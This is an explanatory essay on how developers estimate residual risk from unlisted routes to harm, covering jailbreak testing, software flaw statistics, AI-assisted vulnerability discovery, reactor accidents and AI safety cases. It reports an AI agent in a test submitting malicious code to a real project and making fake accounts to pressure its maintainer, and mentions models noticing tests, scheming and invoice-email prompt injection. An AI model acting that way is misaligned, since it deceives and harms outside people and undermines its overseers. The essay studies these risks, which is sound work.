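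Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Fable 5 and another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, but some succeeded, and the remaining weakness was larger than the overall rates suggested. A model can therefore answer particular harmful requests even when testers find no universal jailbreak.

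Two teams working separately could help developers estimate how many weaknesses remain, with a method ecologists use to count fish. If each team finds ten weaknesses and eight are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or 12.5, so the teams have probably found nearly all the weaknesses that such teams can find. If only one is the same, the estimate is 100. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, but some are much harder and both teams will tend to miss those, so the true number is probably higher. Still, if developers repeated the exercise after each round of repairs, a falling estimate would be better evidence than a rising number of testing hours that the set of routes is shrinking.

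By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and it later found one in GPT-5.5. That record is a good reason to expect that skilled testers with enough time will break the next similar system, and a much better reason than the number of possible prompts. The record doesn't show how often a jailbreak would lead to serious harm. AISI notes that a model's compliance may not be a good guide to risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with safeguards at each one.

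Hidden routes are less dangerous than obvious ones if attackers give up before finding them. A cost of $14,000 would deter many criminals, though not a government. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then sell or publish it. FAR.AI says some of the jailbreaks in its tests used components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Developers can block a published jailbreak on systems they run themselves, but not on copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

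## The record of attacks and accidents in deployed systems

AISI pays its testers to keep trying until a model's safeguards fail, but most people who could attack a system have no such reason to persist. Software has the longest record of what happens when most potential attackers lack that incentive, because billions of people have used large programs for decades, and nearly all of those programs have flaws that nobody has listed.

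### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users ignore most security advice, yet a majority appear to get through each year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by noting that a criminal who attacks people in bulk has to make money on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog will occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account. But finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so hardly anyone tries.

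Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* works through the economics. An attack is worth making only if

average gain per attempt > average cost per attempt,

where the average includes the attempts that fail, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. If there were two million criminals and two billion users, each criminal would have a thousand users to attack. Many criminals therefore prefer methods that cost little more for a million targets than for a thousand, such as mass phishing emails. Only a few kinds of attack work like this, and they are easy to notice.

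Any attack that takes effort for each victim requires a cheap way to choose victims. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be profitable to attack, and the criminal needs one success in every 20 attempts. He then has to find some visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable people as among everyone else. For comparison, an abnormal mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. The problem gets worse as good targets get rarer. A sign that is right 90% of the time when one target in 100 is profitable is right about 0.9% of the time when one in 100,000 is. (Herley gives 0.09%, but his approximation is inaccurate here.)

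Attackers also have trouble collecting money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with a stolen password needs an accomplice to receive the money and forward it in a way that can't be reversed. These accomplices are scarcer than stolen passwords. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

A system can have endless routes to harm yet suffer little, because few people have a good reason to follow any given route. But this explanation covers only attackers who want money and have to choose among many targets. A government that wants one company's secrets doesn't need to break even. The explanation also fails if attacks cost nothing, as Herley acknowledges. He thought cost was the main limit on attackers, but AI could lower that cost by doing the research on each victim. Some attacks on AI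 agents are already nearly free. For example, the fraudsters who hid instructions in their invoice emails were sending those emails anyway.

### How many known flaws attackers use

The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of software flaws that attackers have exploited. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the company added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in those six months. Other measures differ because they count different things. According to CIO Dive, VulnCheck found that attackers exploited less than 1% of flaws in 2025. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that attackers have been seen exploiting about 6% of all flaws ever published. Flaws can also stay useful to attackers for a long time, and 38% of the exploitation attempts Cyentia counted targeted flaws more than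 ten years old.

A low percentage of exploited flaws doesn't mean there is little danger. VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, but the number of newly exploited flaws was 10% higher than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws was 45% higher. Anyone can lower the ratio by publishing more harmless flaws.

Attackers exploited about 23% of the 495 flaws on or before the day they were published. These roughly 116 flaws were unlisted routes to harm for anyone who relied on public lists, and prompt patching would not have closed them in time. The other three quarters were on a public list before anyone reported an attack that used them.

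### Whether the flaws run out

If each program has a fixed stock of flaws, finding and fixing them should eventually make the rest scarce. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this effect in a public database. He found no reliable fall in the discovery rate for any of the four systems he examined: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs, in a way that he expected to exaggerate any decline. Even so, half the flaws took years to find. Rescorla gives this half-life as 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another, and his fitted curve implies 2.8.

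He drew an uncomfortable conclusion. Publishing a flaw along with its repair lets criminals attack everyone who is slow to install the repair. It reduces total harm only if

chance that criminals would have found the flaw × (harm from secret attacks + harm after publication) > harm after publication.

If attacks after a flaw is published would cost $1 million, and secret attacks by criminals who found it first would add $500,000, publishing saves money only if there was more than a two-thirds chance that criminals would have found the flaw themselves. If there are so many flaws that searchers barely reduce the number, two searchers will seldom find the same one, and the chance will be much lower than that. Rescorla suggested spending less on finding flaws and more on recovering from attacks.

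Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, got a more hopeful result from better data. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and used its source code to work out when each flaw had entered. Over seven and a half years, people reported 87 flaws that had been there from the start, 58 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, with one apparently left out of the comparison. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted well implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, leaving about 42 undiscovered. Progress was slow, since half of the reported flaws had lasted at least 2.6 years.

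Later work supports this for well-maintained programs but not for software in general. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) followed OpenBSD for 22 years and Firefox for nine, and found that both became more secure, although new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* found no general rise or fall in security bugs across projects, but strong upward and downward trends in some of them.

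These trends are difficult to interpret because nobody recorded how hard people were looking. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, had few known flaws until 2014, when researchers revealed a severe one called Heartbleed. Developers then started searching properly, and by the end of 2016 they had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) concludes that a small number of known flaws may mean only that a project makes little effort to find them.

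### When searching becomes cheap

Those studies were all done when finding a flaw usually took hours of skilled work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that the company gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw and writing a program that exploits it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks that require many steps.

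The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations reported serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 average. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The cause hardly matters to a defender who wants to know how many unlisted routes people will discover, because the number rises whether each search gets better or people run more searches.

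Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thinks that cheap searching favours defenders. It used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single release. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months together. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues as follows:

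1. Attackers have had the advantage because they can spend months looking for one flaw, while defenders have to find them all.
2. AI can now find every kind of flaw that the best human researchers can, and do it cheaply.
3. AI hasn't found any flaws that such researchers couldn't have found, and probably won't, because people designed Firefox in parts that a person can understand.
4. The flaws are finite, so defenders can find them all.

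The first two steps are a good reason to expect defenders to gain ground. The last step is not justified, because a finite stock of flaws can still be too large to exhaust, and developers keep adding to it. Suppose developers add 100 flaws a year and searchers remove 20% of the flaws present each year. The stock settles at 500, where removals equal additions. If AI helps searchers remove 80% instead, the stock settles at 125. But if AI also leads developers to add 400 flaws a year, perhaps because they write four times as much code, the stock returns to 500. Mozilla acknowledges part of this problem in a footnote, warning that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

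The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, shows how hard it is to tell when few vulnerabilities remain. In April 2026, its lead maintainer reported in *Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, 2026) that security reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, when the rate had already more than doubled. About 15% or 16% of the reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. In May, Mythos Preview flagged five problems in curl, and Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed one, of low severity. Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could find. On November 5, an automated Anthropic scanner sent Stenberg 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. If these are real as often as the reports in April were, about seven will be confirmed. The May result had mainly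 shown what Mythos Preview could find with the set-up used then.

Cheap searching has also found weaknesses that careful human review missed. HAWK was a method for signing digital documents, designed to resist quantum computers and under consideration as an American standard. Experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and one researcher took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make the work about 18 billion billion times smaller. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

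Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no users. It does make a hard but unsuccessful search by experts weaker evidence that no route to harm exists, at least where AI hasn't searched too. How much weaker depends on how many other methods AI has attacked without success, and those failures get less news coverage.

So far, finding more flaws hasn't led to a matching increase in attacks. Of the 1,061 vulnerabilities Garrity counted that were found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, and the equivalent counts were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Herley's economics would predict this if attackers were limited by money and motive rather than by a shortage of flaws. But many attacks come months or years after a flaw is published, and the strongest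 models were not yet widely available. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to believe nobody can keep such abilities from hostile actors any longer.

### An AI agent that attacked a real project

An AI agent pursuing a task doesn't have to make a profit, as Herley's criminals do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

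People had foreseen this kind of route, and somebody had already used it. In March 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, urged the maintainer to share control. Writers on AI risk had also warned for years that an agent might use real people and computers to reach its goal. Even so, AISI's testers apparently didn't expect this route in their test, since they had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off.

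When AISI replayed the scenario, the model didn't attack less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

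Anyone estimating how often agents choose harmful routes without an attacker's help would need to know how many similar tasks agents have carried out without choosing one.

### Predicted and actual reactor accidents

The best-known predicted accident rate that people can compare with what happened comes from nuclear engineering. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by the engineer Norman Rasmussen for American regulators, traced how failures could combine to melt the core of either of two reactors. It used fault trees, like the one about cars that later misled students and mechanics, and event trees, which follow an accident forward from its first failure. Its best estimate was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), with an upper bound of about six in the same period.

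The regulators then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis and colleagues (1978) found that nobody can make such trees mathematically complete. They argued that analysts need only give reasonable assurance that the sequences they leave out add little to the risk. They couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the risk was too high or too low, but they thought it had greatly understated its margin of error. For instance, the study made reactors look safer than they were by paying too little attention to fires and earthquakes, but also more dangerous because it couldn't account for the ways operators might improvise to control an accident. Lewis and colleagues didn't infer from the incomplete trees that an accident was likely, and they recommended using the method more widely, with more realistic margins of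 error.

Since then, three accidents have melted five reactor cores: one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident here because a single tsunami led to all three. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about one accident at the best estimate and about six at the upper bound. If the best estimate were right and accidents were independent, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more.

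The best estimate was therefore probably too low for the world's reactors, but not by a factor of a hundred. The comparison is rough, partly because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two the study examined. American reactors have had one such accident in about 5,000 reactor-years, and the best estimate gives a 22% chance of at least one over that many reactor-years. Counting partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would make the record look worse. Operators and regulators also made changes after each accident, so the later years of the record reflect safer reactors than those Rasmussen's team studied.

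The official inquiries into the three accidents make it possible to ask whether the safety analyses had listed what went wrong.

| Accident | What analysts had considered | What they had left out | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Loss of cooling water through a valve that sticks open | Operators turning down the emergency cooling because they misread the water level | A similar valve stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977 |
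| Chernobyl | A break in a large cooling pipe | Control rods that briefly raised the power as they entered the core | Engineers saw the effect at a Lithuanian plant in 1983 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Tsunamis up to about 6 metres | A tsunami of about 14 metres that flooded the backup power | The owner's own calculation in 2008 gave waves of up to 15.7 metres |

In all three accidents, the analysts had left out the decisive step, although the *Reactor Safety Study* had covered Three Mile Island if the accident sequences are defined more broadly. Somebody in the industry had foreseen the missing step in each case. The analyses were incomplete mostly because warnings hadn't reached the people who could act on them, or because those people hadn't acted, rather than because nobody could have imagined the accidents.

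If engineers guard well against the sequences they list, nearly all the accidents that still happen will follow other sequences, even if those were a small part of the original risk. A high share of accidents from unlisted sequences therefore doesn't show that those sequences were more probable from the start. Suppose that listed sequences would have caused 90 accidents and unlisted ones 10, and that safeguards prevent 99% of the listed kind. About 92% of the remaining accidents will then follow unlisted sequences, although listing has prevented most of the harm.

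### Gaps in the record

Victims don't notice every attack, and companies don't report every one they notice. If a hidden instruction leads a company's AI agent to pay a false invoice, the accountant may record an ordinary fraud and never learn that the agent was the target. The number of exploited flaws is therefore higher than VulnCheck's 495. The share of flaws that attackers exploit could still be lower than 1.4%, because people haven't found all the harmless flaws either. Reactor meltdowns are much harder to miss, so the nuclear record is more reliable even though it contains only three accidents.

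The evidence also has survivorship bias. Researchers can study how flaws decline in OpenBSD, Firefox and curl because people have maintained these programs for decades. Abandoned programs leave no such history, and some of them are still running. The decline in OpenBSD's flaws is therefore a poor guide to how secure an AI agent will be if a small company built it last month and no longer maintains it.

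Nobody would be left to record human extinction, so every record that people can consult will show that it hasn't happened, whether the risk was large or small. But if AI had caused a disaster that killed a million people, the survivors would know about it, so the absence of such a disaster from the record is some evidence that they aren't happening every year.

That evidence is weak. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years without a catastrophe. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, this record excludes only an annual chance above about 53%, with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the chance stayed the same while the systems changed enormously. Four years without a catastrophe is slight evidence against a yearly risk of 10% and no evidence for one. Nuclear engineers were in a similar position in 1975, but they could measure how often pumps and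 valves failed and calculate the risk of an accident from those rates. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the steps by which an AI system might cause a catastrophe. Incidents like the one at AISI could help establish these rates if developers also counted the occasions when nothing went wrong.

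## How safety cases treat the risk that remains

Companies often have to decide whether to release an AI system before anyone knows how often such systems fail. In nuclear power, aviation and several other industries, developers support decisions like this with a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and some AI companies now include it in their safety policies. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable, not that nothing can go wrong. This includes the risk from *hazards*, or potential sources of harm, that nobody has listed.

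### The claim that the list is complete enough

Engineers commonly build a safety case from *claims* about the system and its surroundings, *evidence* such as test results, and *arguments* that connect the evidence to the claims. Suppose the firm wants to show that its email agent won't cause any single loss of more than $5,000. It might divide this into four smaller claims:

1. The agent can't make a payment of more than $5,000. The evidence is the proof about the payment program, with a check that every payment goes through it.
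2. The agent can't send customer records outside the firm. The evidence is that the mail server blocks outgoing attachments.
3. The agent's summaries won't persuade the financial controller to pay a large false invoice by hand. The evidence is a clean run of 1,000 test emails.
4. The agent can't cause a loss of more than $5,000 in any other way. The evidence is a two-day meeting at which staff tried to think of one.

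The main claim follows from all four statements together, but not from the first three alone, however good the evidence for them. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) call statements like the fourth *completeness claims* and recommend writing them down, because developers otherwise tend to assume them without noticing.

A reviewer then looks for *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why part of the case might be false. Barrett and colleagues describe three types:

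- A *rebutting* defeater is evidence against the claim itself. If the agent can accept offers by email, it could commit the firm to a $50,000 contract, so the completeness claim is false.
- An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps the tester skimmed the 1,000 summaries and missed some false ones.
- An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The mail server does block attachments, but the agent could paste customer records into the body of a message.

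Engineers have systematic ways to search for missing hazards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes one called a hazard and operability study. A team takes each thing a system does and asks what would happen if the system did none of it, more of it, less of it, and so on. If the team also asked what else the agent might do when it should send a routine reply, someone might think of accepting an offer. But this method can't show that the team has found every hazard. Published lists of AI risks can also help, though Ziosi and colleagues note that such lists may give a misleading sense of completeness. The paper counts identifying unknown risks among the field's unsolved problems.

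The completeness claim is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues sketch a simple, illustrative case that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe because developers have controlled two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction and *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But even perfect control of both wouldn't rule out a catastrophic cyberattack, so the case needs either a completeness claim or a more modest conclusion about those two dangers.

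The firm could claim that the unlisted ways to lose more than $5,000 are together improbable enough, rather than that there are none. Lewis's group similarly thought reactor analysts should show that the sequences they left out added little to the risk. The firm can support this weaker claim without lengthening its list by removing one of the agent's abilities, such as its authority to make contracts.

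### What older standards do with the remainder

*ISO 14971*, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires a manufacturer to identify the known and foreseeable hazards, but not every possible one. The manufacturer must reduce the risk from each and judge the residual risk by criteria it set in advance. If a residual risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it. It must also judge all the residual risks together, since many small ones can add up. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must collect information from users and check for hazards it had failed to recognise.

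Manufacturers therefore deal with unlisted hazards partly by continuing to look for them. This is reasonable for an insulin pump, because a hidden fault will probably injure only a few patients before the manufacturer corrects it. The approach is much less reassuring if the first failure could be catastrophic.

*ISO 21448* addresses unknown hazards more directly. It covers harm that a car causes when nothing in it has broken, for example because a camera misreads an unusual scene. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They can deal with known hazardous scenarios individually, and they look for unknown ones by driving and simulating the car in many conditions. They also need evidence that the car will seldom meet the hazardous scenarios they miss.

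How much evidence they need depends on what "seldom" means. If the target were one fatal crash per 100 million miles, developers would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, by the rule of three. They therefore also rely on simulation and on more common events, such as near misses. The firm could do something similar by having its agent draft replies for a few months while staff decide whether to send them. This would reveal little about attackers, though, and ISO 21448 doesn't cover deliberate attacks on a car's computers.

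Under British safety law, whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", or *ALARP*. They can refuse a further precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, which is stricter than comparing the cost with the expected loss. If a barrier at a chemical plant would prevent deaths and injuries valued at $1 million, the owner would normally have to build it if it cost $1.5 million, but probably not if it cost $50 million. Some industries also set limits. Ziosi and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

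Assessors can't apply the ALARP test to a hazard that nobody has identified, because they can't estimate how far a precaution would reduce the risk from it. But they can apply it to precautions that limit the damage from many hazards at once, such as a reactor's containment building or a reliable way to switch off an AI system.

Feakins and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They worry that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to carry infinite severity, and they present ALARP as a way to avoid this problem. It helps only partly, because a developer can't tell whether the cost of a safeguard is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes without some estimate of that risk. Feakins and colleagues also want a named *risk owner* to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, a developer trains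 a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, adds further safeguards for requests that get through, and accepts that the training may make the model more inclined to flatter its users. The owner knows what they are accepting here because flattery is a listed risk, but for unlisted hazards they can accept only a rough estimate of the total risk.

### Doubts that stay in the case

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure how much confidence a safety case can justify. They applied *Assurance 2.0*, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to the part of a cyberattack safety case that covers new kinds of attack AI might make possible. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer claims that it would notice such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. It allows one day for detection, five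 to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence for these steps. They also assigned a confidence level to each of the four assumptions connecting the evidence to the seven-day claim. Multiplying all seven figures, which assumes the parts are independent, gave them about 20% confidence in the claim. They also tried a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so this method gave no confidence in the claim.

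Better evidence would raise these figures, but the standard is hard to meet. To be 95% confident in a claim that depends on seven parts, a developer must be about 99.3% confident in each, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. A full safety case has many more parts, so reaching 95% would require even more confidence in each.

This arithmetic can make a more thorough case look worse. Suppose a developer has 95% confidence in a case that doesn't mention completeness, then adds a completeness claim in which it has 90% confidence. Its overall confidence drops to about 86% because it has counted a doubt it previously ignored, although the system is exactly as safe as before. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using such figures to compare versions of a case, not as absolute probabilities, but even a comparison will favour the version that leaves out a doubt. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews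 with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view.

To get more reproducible probabilities, Barrett and colleagues also asked 50 instances of a small OpenAI model, playing different kinds of expert, how likely eight defeaters were to prove correct. Seven of the eight received probabilities between 62% and 73%, and repeated runs gave similar answers. The same method had given well-calibrated forecasts on 100 questions with known answers. But instances of one model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that their estimates for the defeaters are right, and nobody has yet been able to check those estimates.

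Some doubts will remain after every attempt to resolve them. Under Assurance 2.0, developers must then assess the risk from each *residual doubt* and decide explicitly whether to accept it. Barrett and colleagues find that unlisted hazards make this circular:

1. Developers can't foresee every kind of attack, so they monitor the system after release.
2. They can't be sure that the monitoring would detect an attack nobody has foreseen, so a residual doubt remains.
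3. To decide whether to accept that doubt, they must estimate how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do.
4. They can't estimate this convincingly, because nobody has foreseen the attack.

Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, which means limiting harm and recovering from it. The firm could keep backups that the agent can't alter and hold only a modest balance in the account the agent uses. Both measures would reduce the damage from attacks the firm hasn't imagined.

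They leave open whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence above its original level or only restore it. By Bayes' rule, resolving one should raise confidence above that level only if the reviewers searched hard enough that they would probably have found any other serious problem.

Developers may also leave defeaters open without explaining why the risk is acceptable. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims that its developers don't share. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. It listed several defeaters and called them important, but said that the case would hold in the near future.

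Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed this case from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They assumed that DeepMind had judged the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no explanation of why anyone should accept them. They also raised defeaters of their own, meaning reasons the case's argument might fail. One was that harm can happen without stealth, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

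The reviewers conclude that nobody can accept a safety case's residual risks while it has unmitigated defeaters. Taken literally, this conclusion would block every system, because someone can always doubt that a list of hazards is complete. Their request for an estimate and an explanation is more reasonable. They had little contact with DeepMind and couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide whether to release Gemini. If the case was only a research exercise, DeepMind may not have accepted any risk on the basis of it.

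### When the argument itself is wrong

A missing hazard is only one way for a safety case to go wrong. It may also depend on a false theory, an oversimplified model or a mistake in the arithmetic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really calculating what it would be if the argument were correct. To find the overall probability, people also have to allow for a flaw:

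chance of harm = (chance the argument is sound × chance of harm if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × chance of harm if it is flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the chance of harm at one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the case has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of harm if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, to the chance of harm. That is 10,000 times the figure in the case. Lowering the figure to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total risk, so the developer would do better to look for flaws.

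According to Ziosi and colleagues, American aviation regulators want failures that would prevent a safe landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. But an analyst can be wrong about which failures are that serious. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly correct a control system that wrongly pushed the nose down, so it didn't treat that failure as catastrophic. Two crashes that began with this failure killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

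The chance of harm if the argument is flawed matters as much as the chance of a flaw, and is often harder to estimate. It is roughly the chance of harm that a reasonable person would estimate if they had never heard the argument. Ord and colleagues conclude that the risks from the Large Hadron Collider are larger than the official estimates. This doesn't mean the risks are large, because a flaw in a safety argument isn't itself evidence of danger.

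A second safety argument, like a second safeguard, helps most if it would fail for different reasons than the first. If each argument had an independent 0.1% chance of being flawed, the risk from both being flawed would be one in 100 million, compared with one in 100,000 for a single argument. But if both depend on the same list of hazards, a single omission may invalidate both.

The same calculation applies to predictions of disaster. Suppose an argument implies a 99.5% chance of catastrophe, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 82%, which is still alarming, but the chance of survival rises from 0.5% to about 18%.

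### What developers have promised to look for

Most leading AI developers publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. Nine of the twelve developers scored 0% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

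These scores are for documents, so 0% means that a developer made no such commitment in its framework. It may still have looked for unknown risks. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper, but that didn't commit it to continuing the work. Developers can make such a commitment, as OpenAI did in an earlier version of its framework. OpenAI set up work to identify new categories of risk and acknowledged that the existing categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues separately scored the search for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere each received 50% for their processes, while nine of the twelve developers received 10% or less.

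The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published a later assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to June 2026. The index describes what developers say about unknown risks but doesn't score those statements separately. A panel of outside experts graded each framework as a whole.

| Developer | What its framework says about finding unknown risks | Grade for the whole framework |
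|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Literature reviews, expert advice, internal research and monitoring after release, but no specific search before release | B− |
| OpenAI | Adversarial testing, red-teaming and rewards for people who report flaws | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether there are other areas of severe risk | C |
| Meta | Exercises to work out whether models with new capabilities could pose new risks | C− |
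| xAI | No specific process | D |

DeepSeek and Mistral, which had published no framework, both received an F. Alibaba and Z.ai had none either and received a D−.

OpenAI's entry looks much better than its score from Stelling and colleagues, but the company hadn't updated its framework since April 2025, so the two assessments seem to count different things. OpenAI's testing is meant to find unknown weaknesses in its systems, while Stelling and colleagues wanted a process for discovering new kinds of risk. A developer could be good at finding new jailbreaks and still overlook a kind of harm it never tests for.

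Few developers say clearly how much risk they would accept. All twelve developers assessed scored below 25% for defining this in terms outsiders could check. Many frameworks instead set capability thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill that triggers stronger safeguards. Some developers also compare a new model's risk with that of models already available. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, allowed the company to consider how much risk a model would add relative to competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can then grow without anyone noticing. If each of ten successive models were 5% riskier than the one before, every step would look small, but the last would be 63% riskier than the original model.

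### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks. They must also judge that both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. A developer can therefore comply even if its list of risks later turns out to be incomplete, provided that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the missing ones.

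Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and mitigate *systemic risks*, which are risks of large-scale harm from such models. They can show compliance by following a code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the code requires developers to always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, write scenarios for each risk, and include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviour. A developer that signs the code has therefore agreed to look for some unlisted dangers, even if its own framework scored 0% for this.

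The code also requires developers to explain in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk and their safeguards. They may go ahead only if they judge the systemic risks acceptable. But the code doesn't set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so each developer largely chooses its own standard.

California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines may make developers keep their promises, but they also give developers a reason to promise less.

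### Whether safety cases encourage bias

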